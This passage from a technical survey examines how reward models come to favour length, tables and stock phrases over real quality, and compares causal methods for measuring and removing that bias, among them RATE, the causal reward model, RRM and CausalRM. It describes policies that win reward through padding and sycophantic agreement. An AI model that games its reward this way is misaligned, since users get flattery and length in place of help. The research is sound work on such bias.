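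Whether a feature is relevant or spurious also depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose the true reward is 2C, and the list contains content, layout and suitability for a table. Layout is relevant, because the reward contains the term S·T. If we add a measure of comprehension to the list, layout becomes spurious, even though the responses and their effects on readers stay the same, because layout makes no further difference to the reward once comprehension is known.

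Lamparth and colleagues classify common corrections as associational. These corrections estimate how strongly the reward depends on a feature in some collection of responses, then subtract that contribution, so the result depends on the collection. In the table example, suppose 60 percent of tables suit their content, and suitability is otherwise unrelated to the amount of content. A regression of the rating on content and layout then gives tables a coefficient of 1.4, which is the direct effect of 0.8 plus 0.6 from suitability. Subtracting 1.4 lowers A from 4.8 to 3.4, a tie with B, although 1.0 of the table's 1.8 points reflects real help under the original equations. If 90 percent of the tables suited their content, the coefficient would be 1.7, even further from the direct effect, and A would lose.

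Lamparth and colleagues say that dividing a single feature's influence among paths requires interventions, trusted labels of true quality, or the assumption that some relationship stays the same across datasets. In the rival equations, editing only the text leaves the ambiguity in place, so the interventions would have to act on comprehension itself.

### What the remedies assume

Mediation researchers have developed several ways to work around effects that can't be identified. One is to use a random draw, which can also serve as a reference value. Interventional effects take this draw from one treatment group. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as analogs of natural effects. For example, if each response gets a layout drawn at random from those the old model uses for the same prompt, we don't need to know which layout that model would have chosen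 in the same random circumstances.

But the draw also changes the question, because it ignores any connection between a particular response's layout and its other characteristics. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) emphasizes this distinction for natural path-specific effects, where a variable that appears twice under the same treatment must take the same individual's value both times.

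Díaz introduced recanting twins in 2023, a method that randomizes the witness itself, here the layout. One route uses the layout that a model actually produced, and the other uses a "twin" drawn independently from the layouts that model tends to produce. The total effect then splits into one part for each path and a remainder that reflects the witness's role in both paths. If a path has no effect for anyone, its part is zero, so a nonzero part shows that the path matters.

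Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) investigated how well twin effects approximate the natural ones in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. The two are equal when the outcome is linear and the witness and mediator don't interact in it. The equation R = 2C + 0.8·S meets this condition, so twin effects would give the right answer in the table example if someone measured comprehension. The signs of the two effects also agree if a path affects everyone in the same direction. That seems doubtful for tables, which may help some readers and confuse others.

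The approximation can be poor when effects vary in direction. Le and colleagues combined 320 parameter settings with several types of variables in simulations. The twin effect had the opposite sign to the natural effect in 5 to 43 percent of settings, depending on the scenario, and the two approaches ranked the paths differently in 15 to 56 percent. With continuous variables throughout, the sign was wrong in 8.1 percent of settings for the path that runs only through the witness and in 18.8 percent for the path that continues through the mediator.

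Disagreements became more frequent as the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments became more negative. In medicine nobody can observe this correlation. For language models, researchers can at least run both models on the same prompts, though they can't observe the part of the correlation that comes from random sampling. Most models probably use tables for similar questions, which would make the correlation positive. For binary outcomes, such as winning or losing a comparison, Le and colleagues also derive bounds on the gap between twin and natural effects using only identifiable quantities, so a researcher could check whether the gap might be large enough to matter.

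Proximal methods address a different problem, unmeasured variables. They use two proxies, observed variables that each carry information about the hidden one. Bai and colleagues apply them to prenatal care, which may reduce premature births partly by preventing preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Prenatal care may also persuade mothers to stop smoking, and withdrawal symptoms could make preeclampsia worse. Smoking is a recanting witness. Unrecorded experiences such as violence or racism may also affect all the variables. Earlier analyses that combined the routes through preeclampsia found that adequate care increased the risk of premature birth through those routes.

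The method isolates the path care → preeclampsia → premature birth, which bypasses smoking. It still requires cross-world independence, now given the hidden variables as well as the measured ones. The proxies must also vary enough to reflect every relevant difference in the hidden variables, a condition called completeness. Wu and colleagues extend the method to cases where the witness is hidden. If the witness has a limited number of values, each proxy must have at least as many.

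These methods would not separate the two effects of style. With style as the witness, they isolate the path model → comprehension → rating, which leaves out both contested routes. In preference data, the hidden variable is comprehension, which is a mediator. Wu and colleagues mention related work that uses proxies for hidden mediators, which seems closer to what reward modeling needs. A quiz and a written summary might be two imperfect measures of what a reader understood. But a quiz whose questions copied the table's column headings would probably be a bad proxy, because the table could improve quiz scores without improving comprehension.

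Separable effects avoid nested counterfactuals by dividing the cause into parts that researchers can change separately. For example, a table aligns information in rows and columns, but also adds borders, shading and a professional look. Researchers could produce four versions of response A: prose, bare columns, prose in a decorated box, and a full table. If the versions were rated 3.0, 4.0, 3.8 and 4.8, respectively, alignment would add 1.0 point and decoration 0.8.

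This experiment assumes that alignment affects the rating only through comprehension and that decoration affects it only through impression. It doesn't require cross-world independence or a measure of comprehension. The assumption could fail, because neat columns may look professional even without borders, and some of the 1.0 point would then come from impression. A comprehension test could expose the worst failures. If readers of the bare columns understood no more than readers of the prose but still gave higher ratings, alignment must have affected the ratings in some other way.

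## Can the style of a response be changed and nothing else?

Comparing bare columns with a decorated box assumes that an editor can change only one aspect of a response. If so, developers could have a trained reward model score two versions of a response that differ only in length or layout, and the difference between the scores would be the total effect of that feature.

Scores of unedited responses can't show whether a judge is scoring quality or style. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves a version of this for panels of language models that act as judges. Suppose one judge scores only quality and another scores only style, and quality and style vary independently and by the same amount. If the judges swapped roles, the overall pattern of scores would be the same, so no number of scores could show which judge to trust. Changing only the style of some responses would show this, because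 only the style judge's scores would change.

Shin and Sala have their judges score original and rewritten versions of the same inputs, then give less weight to whatever changes between the two. On 11 of 12 datasets, their method beat every other way of combining judges that they tested, by up to 5.3 percentage points where they measured accuracy. But if a rewrite also lowers quality, the method will treat sensitivity to quality as sensitivity to style.

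### Responses that cannot exist

Some pairs of responses that differ in only one feature are impossible to make. Lamparth and colleagues state a condition called feature realizability, which requires that for almost every response in the data, there is another possible response with a different value of the feature and the same values of all the other listed features. In their example, one can usually lengthen a response without adding exclamation marks, but a ten-character response can't contain fifty of them. Bullet points and headings have the same problem. Confidence and flattery mostly avoid it, because they aren't counts of items in the text.

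If the condition fails, their definition of a spurious feature fails too. If no two responses differ only in a given feature, that feature can't make a difference among otherwise matching responses, so it counts as spurious under the definition however much readers care about it.

A response can usually be shortened, but the shorter version tends to lose other features too. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, cut 519 long Korean answers at a sentence boundary to match the lengths of much shorter ones. The share of answers with a hedge fell from 51.5 to 23.5 percent, with a clarifying question from 33.7 to 8.7 percent, and with a list from 58.0 to 15.2 percent. Answers tend to state a view first and qualify it later.

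Han then had a model write short answers that kept the hedges and questions. Preserving these features raised the share of answers that ended on a question from 4.6 percent for the long answers to 15.2 percent for the short ones.

### Combinations that never occur

Positivity is a related condition, but it concerns the data. It requires that every combination of content and feature value we want to compare can occur in them:

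P(S = s | Q = q) > 0 for every feature value s to be compared and every content q that occurs

A model may be perfectly capable of writing short answers and still never write one. The short answers are then realizable, but positivity fails.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to length-controlled AlpacaEval. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data contain no evidence about its win rate at equal length, and the benchmark doesn't check for this.

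The benchmark's regression shows what goes wrong. If we leave out the difficulty of the instruction, the log-odds of a win are the model's lead in strength, θ, plus the length term φ·tanh(d/sd). Suppose every answer is so much longer than the baseline's that tanh is close to 1. The data then determine only the sum θ + φ. A win rate of 60 percent means that the sum is about 0.4, which leaves at least two explanations:

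- θ = 0.4 and φ = 0, so the model would still win 60 percent of the time at equal length.
- θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, so it would win only 40 percent of the time.

Both fit the data equally well. The benchmark's penalty on large values of φ favors the first, so the model would get credit for wins that may be due to the length of its responses.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in one of their experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model, and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, but its best gain on one version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, was only 2.5 points. Another training method raised the MixEval-Hard score by 7.7 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 5.1, and it lengthened answers by 520 characters. This evidence is only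 suggestive, because an average increase doesn't show how often the answers were as short as the baseline's. The researchers propose asking such a model for shorter or longer answers, which would supply the missing combinations.

### Traces of the rewriter

A language model can also supply missing combinations by rewriting existing responses, but it rarely changes only what it should. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve answers minimally and to copy every part that needed no correction. The original and revised answers had 43 percent of their tokens (words or pieces of words) in common, compared with 39 percent for two separate answers from the same model. The task was to improve the answers, not to restyle them, but the result suggests that a supposedly minimal edit can change much of a response.

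*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which trains on rewritten answers, describes ideal textual counterfactuals as intractable and uses approximations instead. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two language models grade such approximations, giving each rewrite a score from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and preserving everything else. One grader is also the model that writes the rewrites, so it may well overlook its own habits in rewriting.

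### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to make the errors cancel. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, measures how a reward model responds to an attribute such as length or positive sentiment. Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of response y that is meant to set the attribute to w and change nothing else. The method has four steps:

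1. Rewrite each response so that the attribute takes the opposite value.
2. Rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original value.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
4. Average these differences over all the responses.

If R is the reward, the difference for one response is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has W = 1

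δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the original has W = 0

The score of the original response doesn't appear in either formula. A movie review from Reber and colleagues' experiments shows why. The review began with a vowel, was full of typos and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o was asked to make it begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect, which is surely right.

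One can also average δ separately over the responses that originally had the attribute and those that didn't. The two averages can differ for good reasons. In the table example, a table adds 1.8 points when the content suits a table and 0.8 when it doesn't. If the content suits a table in 90 percent of the responses that have one but in only 20 percent of the prose responses, the average effect is 1.7 points in the first group and 1.0 in the second.

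### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides everything about a response other than W into two parts. Z contains the attributes that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and ξ contains those that it may change, such as spelling. It then makes two main assumptions:

- Each rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from the same distribution, whether the rewrite adds the attribute or removes it.
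- The reward is a sum, R = a(W, Z) + b(ξ), so the attributes that rewriting may change don't interact with the others.

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

E[δ] = a(1, Z) + E[b(ξ)] − a(0, Z) − E[b(ξ)] = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z)

which is the effect of the attribute on the original response. If the reward is also bounded and the responses are a random sample, the estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient, and that the theorem only shows that the approach can work.

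The RATE paper tests its method on constructed cases where the right answer is roughly known. In one, it adds typos only to movie reviews that begin with a vowel, then measures the effect of an initial vowel on scores from the reward model FsfairX. The true effect is close to zero. Comparing average scores gave an increasingly negative estimate as more typos were added, as did comparing originals with single rewrites. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

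A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length on its output. Across samples of about 9,000 reviews, the share of positive reviews that were long was raised from 50 to 100 percent. The simple comparison's estimate closely followed this artificial correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, while RATE's remained stable. A third test, on 5,148 responses, measured the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, so the second rewrite made less difference.

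The correction can be large for real reward models. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly sampled answers from a collection of online explanations, with their scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Averaged over the eight, the effect of greater length on the score is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that the two figures differ because some of the short originals were untidy and gained most of their reward from being cleaned up.

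For several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The preference for longer responses that Shinoda and colleagues found in FsfairX is an association of the kind these comparisons measure. The developers of a successor to FsfairX designed it to reduce several biases. When measured with RATE, the reduction in length bias was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

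### When the errors do not cancel

The first assumption fails when adding a feature causes different side effects from removing it. Response A from the table example rates 4.8 with its table and 3.0 in prose, a true difference of 1.8. Suppose a rewriter also tidies the wording, which raises the rating of any rewritten response by 0.5. If we start from the prose version and add the table, comparing the rewrite with the original gives 5.3 − 3.0 = 2.3. Comparing it with a second rewrite that removes the table again gives 5.3 − 3.5 = 1.8, the true difference.

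Suppose the rewriter also drops a figure worth 0.3 points whenever it turns a table into prose. For a response that starts as prose, the difference becomes 5.3 − 3.2 = 2.1. For one that starts as a table, the first rewrite drops the figure and the second can't restore it, so the difference is 5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8. If half the responses start in each layout, the average is 1.95.

Length seems especially prone to this, because a rewriter has to invent material to lengthen an answer and discard material to shorten it. One of the printed answers listed "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives. GPT-4o lengthened the answer and then shortened it, but the shortened version kept part of the added material, an explanation that the drives suit compact devices.

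The second assumption fails if a feature matters more in tidy text than in untidy text. RATE compares two tidy versions, so it would measure a larger effect than the feature has in the original responses.

The method can also do worse than a single rewrite when the attribute is poorly defined. One answer in the sample called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup but was labeled as having negative sentiment. The first rewrite made the answer slightly more positive and raised its score from 0.1005 to 0.1023. The second rewrite, which had to make it negative, changed the phrase to "disappointing example" and lowered the score to 0.0506. The estimated effect was 0.052 with two rewrites, compared with 0.002 with one. Reber and colleagues say they read samples to catch such cases and use only datasets where the attribute is consistently well defined.

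As in Reber and colleagues' tests, a developer can check the estimate by adding an artificial correlation between the attribute and something else, then seeing whether the estimate changes. This detects only the errors that the added correlation exposes, and Reber and colleagues concede that judging the quality of a rewrite remains subjective.

Even without any errors, RATE would measure only a total effect, which it couldn't divide between help and impression.

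### Reversing which answer is longer

Editing can also test human raters, though they can't judge thousands of versions as a reward model can. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to compare answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written each answer after being told to make it excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers chose the answer meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time, but that answer was also longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons.

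To find out how much length mattered, the researchers reversed it. They kept each excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one, with the same instructions and a length of

T = 2w_E − w_B

where w_E and w_B are the numbers of words in the excellent answer and the original weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new answer would have about 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on pairs that they had judged before. They had originally chosen the excellent answer 70.3 percent of the time. Against the longer rivals, they chose it only 43.7 percent of the time.

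A simple model divides the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part K that doesn't:

p_before = 0.5 + K + L and p_after = 0.5 + K − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and K = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66 percent of the original advantage over chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for this share runs from about 44 to 94 percent. The model assumes that the excellent answer gained exactly as much from being longer as it later lost from being shorter, and that nothing else about the comparison changed.

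The second part of that assumption is doubtful. An answer with 800 more words may cover more legal issues, in which case the lawyers had a good reason to change their minds. Yang and colleagues therefore don't interpret the 66 percent as length bias. That figure combines the effects of length along two paths, one through useful content and one through the impression it makes, and generating a new answer may have changed the answer's quality in other ways too.

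In the original comparisons, how much the answers differed in length hardly mattered. The lawyers chose the better answer 64.0 percent of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7 percent when it was largest. If each extra word had added useful content, we might expect a clearer trend. But the lawyers may have needed only a rough sense of which answer was more thorough, and relying on that could be a shortcut or a fair judgment.

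### Assigning a length

Another approach is to tell a language model how long its answer should be before it writes. This avoids the traces of a rewriter, and Han used it to study a side effect of training for style. Training a Korean model to write short, plain answers cut their median length from more than 1,300 characters to 152. When people asked about investments, the model also gave about 22 percentage points fewer of the applicable standard warnings, such as that they could lose their principal.

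The obvious explanation is that shorter answers leave out warnings. Han first tested this with a regression that adjusted for length, and the estimated effect of the training changed sign. Han discarded the result because the training had changed the length, so adjusting for length removed part of the effect Han was trying to explain.

In the second test, Han asked the original model and the style-trained one for answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and grouped the answers by requested rather than actual length. Han used two automatic detectors, one strict and one loose, to find the warnings.

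| Requested length | Change in warnings after style training, loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| No request | −22.3 points | −21.8 points |
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

At 100 and 200 characters, the differences are too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the gap disappears when both models get the same length instruction. Han concludes that length is enough to reproduce most of the effect, but that this doesn't identify length as the mediator of the training's effect.

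The distinction matters because at least two causal explanations are consistent with the table. The training may have taught the model to be brief, and shorter answers may have left less room for warnings. Or it may have taught the model to drop caveats and lists, which removed the warnings and made the answers shorter. In either case, asking the original model for a short answer could make it drop its warnings too.

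Each row with a requested length is close to a controlled direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect wouldn't isolate the part due to length, because training and length seem to interact. The gap is larger at 400 and 800 characters than at 100 and 200. The longest request was well below the original model's usual length, so the table doesn't show how the two models would compare at that length.

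Lack of space alone can't explain the missing warnings, because Han also trained a version of the model to include them, and at 100 characters it did so about 60 points more often than the original. However, the stored records for the investment questions aren't enough to confirm which version of the model produced which answers.

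## How can a reward model be trained to ignore a feature?

A developer who finds, by editing responses, that a reward model rewards length or tables can retrain it. Most retraining methods aim at counterfactual invariance, which means that changing the feature doesn't change the reward. These methods change the loss, the data or the network before training, whereas Shinoda and colleagues intervene on the neurons of a trained reward model. Published descriptions of the retraining methods don't always specify which causal paths they block, so we have to infer this from what each method enforces.

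### Penalizing dependence on the feature

Ordinary data rarely contain the pairs of responses that invariance compares, so one can't enforce it directly. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) proposes a substitute. It splits a text into the part that an unwanted factor Z affects and the part it doesn't. An invariant predictor can use only the unaffected part. If nothing else connects that part to Z, the predictions must be statistically independent of Z. When Z is length, for example, one can check this by comparing the predictions for long and short texts.

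Wang and colleagues build their causal reward model on this idea. Under their graph, in which length affects both the response and the rater's label, an invariant reward has to be independent of length. They sort the training responses into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The sum runs over all pairs of bins, P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function from a large family of smooth functions. With common choices of family, it is zero only when the distributions are identical. This penalty is unconditional, and a conditional version is computed separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones.

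Tables can raise rewards because they help readers understand or because they merely impress raters. Both paths separate the two distributions in the same way, so the penalty works against both.

### Independence is not invariance

Wang and colleagues say that independence is "merely a necessary condition" for invariance. In an invented example, half of the prompts ask for a comparison and half for an explanation, and tables are equally common in the answers to both. A reward model gives one point to tables that answer comparison prompts and to prose that answers explanation prompts, and nothing otherwise. Half of the tables and half of the prose answers get a point, so reward is independent of layout and the penalty is zero. Yet changing the layout of any response changes its reward. This dependence on layout is helpful here, because the model rewards tables where they suit the question.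 But a model that rewarded padding in medical answers and punished it in legal ones could also have a penalty of zero.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing a feature would change a prediction. In their simplest case, the feature and the prediction each take two values. If half of the predictions are 1 at each value of the feature, changing the feature could change anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of them. A developer can at least narrow this range for a reward model by editing responses and scoring them again.

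Their other main result is that, in almost every causal model with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that ignore everything the feature affects. If length affected every property of a response, for example, an invariant reward could depend only on the prompt, so it would give all responses to that prompt the same score.

### When better answers are longer

Whether independence is even necessary depends on the causal graph. It isn't necessary if good content tends to make answers longer, or if a third factor, such as the writer's skill, makes them both longer and better.

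Suppose that half of all responses are detailed and deserve 4 points, and half are thin and deserve 2. Length has no effect on the score a response deserves, but 80 percent of the detailed responses are long, compared with 20 percent of the thin ones. Long responses therefore deserve 3.6 points on average and short ones 2.4. The correct reward is invariant to length, but it still incurs the penalty because of this 1.2-point gap. The simplest way to close the gap is to subtract 1.2 points from every long response.

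| Response | Share of responses | Correct reward | Reward after closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and long | 40% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Detailed and short | 10% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Thin and long | 10% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Thin and short | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Long and short responses now both average 2.4 points. But a short response scores 1.2 points higher than an equally detailed long one, so the correction has created a length bias where there was none. The actual penalty is stricter, since it compares whole distributions and not only averages. In practice, λ determines how closely training matches the two distributions.

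Here content affects length, and invariance would allow that link. Length can also affect content. If a request for a long answer leads a writer to add useful examples, the benefit comes through the path length → content → reward, which invariance forbids. Veitch and colleagues mention a similar path: a very enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. They let the analyst judge whether such a dependence is spurious.

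The conditional version does less damage when the labels indicate quality. If every pair contains one detailed and one thin response and raters always choose the detailed one, all chosen responses should score 4 points and all rejected ones 2, so there is no gap within either group. If the pairs are random and raters choose at random between equally detailed responses, a gap of about 1.0 remains in each group.

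### Tests of the causal reward model

Wang and colleagues tested both versions by training Llama-3 8B policies against the resulting rewards. To test sycophancy, which is agreeing with users regardless of the truth, they added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80 percent of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20 percent. They sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the sentence for 92.67 percent of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64 percent and the conditional one to 19.78 percent.

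The theory of Veitch and colleagues suggests why the conditional version did better. They prove that the right independence condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Here the researchers inserted the sentence after they knew which response was correct, so the label came first. In that case, the theorem requires the reward model's score to be independent of the sentence only among responses with the same label. Requiring independence across all responses would be wrong, because most correct responses contain the sentence and an accurate reward model therefore gives responses with it higher scores on average.

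The test is also narrower than its name suggests, because the user guesses the correct answer in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right" is always true. The result shows that the penalty can remove a stock phrase, but not that it stops a policy from endorsing false beliefs.

The second test used reviews of restaurants, films and shoes. The researchers filtered the training data so that all positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as price, and measured how much that concept alone shifted the trained policy's verdict toward positive or negative. For price in restaurant reviews, this bias score fell from 18.88 to 0.52 with the conditional penalty and to 6.86 with the unconditional one. Accuracy on reviews that mentioned price rose from 71 percent to 99 and 98 percent, respectively. For films, however, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy on reviews with the concept from 73.9 to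 57.6 percent, while the unconditional one raised it to 88.0 percent.

To test for discrimination, they trained on conversations that mention demographic groups, which they sorted into 60 bins, and measured how much race, gender and age influenced the policy's decisions. The average influence fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when the prompts only implied a person's gender, the conditional penalty raised the influence of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

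The results for length were the least conclusive. Policies trained with either version generally won more comparisons against the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple length penalty. Larger values of λ also moved shorter responses up the reward model's rankings. This could mean less bias or the start of overcorrection, and the average length at each rank doesn't distinguish between the two.

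### Comparisons that end in a tie

A different approach leaves the loss alone and adds comparisons that teach the reward model to be indifferent. If two responses differ only in a feature f and the training data label them a tie, one step of training changes the weight on f in proportion to

(½ − p) · (f(A) − f(B))

where p is the probability that the model gives to A winning. As long as the model favors A for having more of f, the step lowers the weight, and the changes stop when the weight reaches zero.

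*RRM*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind, builds such comparisons without writing any new text. It distinguishes a contextual signal, which depends on how well a response fits its prompt, from context-free artifacts, which depend only on the responses. Length and bold text are its standard examples of artifacts. If the signal and the artifacts are perfectly correlated in the training data, no amount of that data can show which of them raters care about. The method breaks the correlation by moving responses between prompts:

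1. Take a prompt with its two responses, and add the four responses to two other prompts chosen at random.
2. Label a response to the original prompt the winner over any response to another prompt.
3. Label two responses to other prompts a tie.

This turns each comparison into 15. A plain answer that lost its original comparison beats a nicely formatted answer to another question, so good formatting predicts the winner less reliably. The researchers kept only the new examples that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong, and these expanded the data from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

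With Gemma-2-9b-it as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54 to 65.57 percent, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58 to 90.62 percent. A policy trained on the new model's choices had a length-controlled win rate of 52.49 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.46 percent for the ordinary reward model and 48.29 percent for ODIN, which discards the length part of the reward. The policy's answers averaged 1,723 characters, down from 2,416. The ties seem to have mattered little, since leaving them out lowered the win rate only to 51.73 percent.

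The definition of an artifact allows a reward model to reward a useful table, because whether a table suits a question depends on the prompt. But the added comparisons never compare two relevant responses, so they can't teach the model to tell a useful table from a useless one. A reward model could also match every added label and keep its full bias for tables by giving every relevant response a large bonus, adding 0.8 points if a relevant response has a table, and giving all irrelevant responses the same low score. The shorter answers suggest that real networks don't keep the full bias, but the paper's formal claim that the augmented data remove the artifact's influence seems too strong.

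### Rewriting for content and length

Kim and colleagues do compare relevant responses, using rewrites. They start from 50,000 pairs in which raters preferred the longer response, and replace the raters' labels with a reference reward model's choices. GPT-4o-mini then writes versions of each response that keep the content but change the length, by adding or removing filler, repetition and formatting. If more than half of the comparisons with these versions reverse the reference model's choice, the pair counts as length-biased. By this test, 47 percent of the pairs were biased.

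Suppose the reference model ranks a long response A above a short response B, but ranks B higher once A is cut to B's length. The training data then includes the shortened A and the original B, with B labeled as the winner. It also pairs each response with a version of the same length but worse content, such as missing details, and labels the original as the winner. Together, the two kinds of pairs give about 412,000 comparisons.

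The method assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing content, and that content explains any preference between responses of equal length. It also assumes that the reference model judges content correctly once the lengths match. Shortening a response may reverse the preference for a good reason, such as a missing explanation, but the method would still record the reversal as a sign of bias.

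The accuracy results are a reason to doubt the reference model and its successors. On RewardBench, where guessing gives 50 percent, the baseline reward model scored 48.6 percent overall and the retrained one 50.6 percent. The baseline did well on ordinary chat (71.8 percent) and badly on safety (33.4 percent), but the retrained model scored between 49 and 53 percent in all four categories. On pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 percent. The retrained model thus stopped preferring long responses, but there is little sign in these results that it learned to recognize good content.

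The policies improved more than this would suggest. Against answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.97 to 37.18 percent and the raw rate from 28.45 to 32.55 percent, while the average answer became 45 percent shorter. Brevity alone can't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote even shorter answers and won only 11.34 percent of the time.

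The pairs block only the paths through which length has an influence when content is fixed, including any help from repetition and format. A developer could preserve that help by changing the labels to prefer the longer version if tests showed that readers understood it better.

A training set can hold only a limited number of constructed comparisons, so Moya and colleagues propose selecting from a fixed pool the ties that would most reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

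### Splitting the representation

The methods described so far require someone to name the feature or construct comparisons that neutralize it. Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one feature can redirect a policy's training toward others, so a method that needs no list of features to correct is attractive. Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM, a reward model that separates causal from non-causal factors, to work without such a list.

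An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and response into an internal representation h, a long list of numbers, and computes the reward from it. CausalRM first converts h into two shorter lists, z_c with 128 numbers for causal factors and z_n with 512 for non-causal ones. Four parts of the training objective shape them:

- The reward depends only on z_c, through the usual loss on raters' choices.
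- A decoder has to reconstruct h from both lists together, with the squared error ‖h − d(z_c, z_n)‖² as a penalty. This keeps the network from throwing away information.
- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to predict the raters' choices from z_n. The rest of the network receives the adversary's training signal with its sign reversed, so it learns to make the adversary fail.
- Two further penalties limit how much information about h each list can carry.

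Nothing in this objective marks length as non-causal. If longer responses win 80 percent of the training comparisons, length helps predict the raters' choices. The adversarial term then pushes length out of z_n, and the preference loss favors keeping it in z_c, the part that determines the reward. The split separates what predicts raters' choices from what doesn't, so it groups raters' biases with the features that should determine the reward. The limit on information may lead the network to drop weak predictors, but a weak predictor can be legitimate.

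CausalRM nonetheless relied less on surface features in the experiments. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of chosen and 20 percent of rejected responses in the training data, and to 30 percent of all responses in the test data. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with training and testing on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.6 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the penalty of Wang and colleagues and 66.7 percent for ODIN, even though the feature to remove was specified for those two methods.

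Removing the adversary from the objective lowered accuracy on this test by 3.3 points, while removing both limits on information lowered it by 24.6 points. Part of the larger drop reflects a generally worse model, because removing both limits also lowered accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems by 9.7 points. Even so, the drop suggests that the limits account for much of this result.

To test the effect of length, the researchers grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and compared the average normalized reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the penalty of Wang and colleagues and 0.12 for ODIN. Correct solutions probably deserve similar scores at any length, so similar averages are a sensible goal here. They would be a less sensible goal for explanations, where longer answers may be better. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large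 Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests invariance more directly by comparing the scores of a rewritten response and a shortened version of the same rewrite. It reports that its regularized reward models are insensitive to the shortening but more sensitive to whether a response stays on topic.

CausalRM was also more accurate than an ordinary reward model when no phrase was added, though by a smaller margin. It chose the better solution 70.1 percent of the time on mathematics, compared with 67.9 percent for the ordinary model, and 85.6 percent of the time on problems from other sources, compared with 83.0 percent. Policies trained against CausalRM gave the right final answer to 74.0 percent of problems, compared with 67.8 percent for those trained against the ordinary model.

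### What a guarantee requires

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when a network is guaranteed to find the right split. They assume that hidden factors generate each text and can, in principle, be recovered from it. Some factors depend on a recorded feature S, such as length, and the rest, Z_C, are independent of it. In their first theorem, they prove that data on texts and S determine Z_C, up to a relabeling that loses no information. The main condition is that S must affect the other factors strongly enough. Specifically, the probability of any set of factor values that isn't defined by Z_C alone must differ between at least two values of S.

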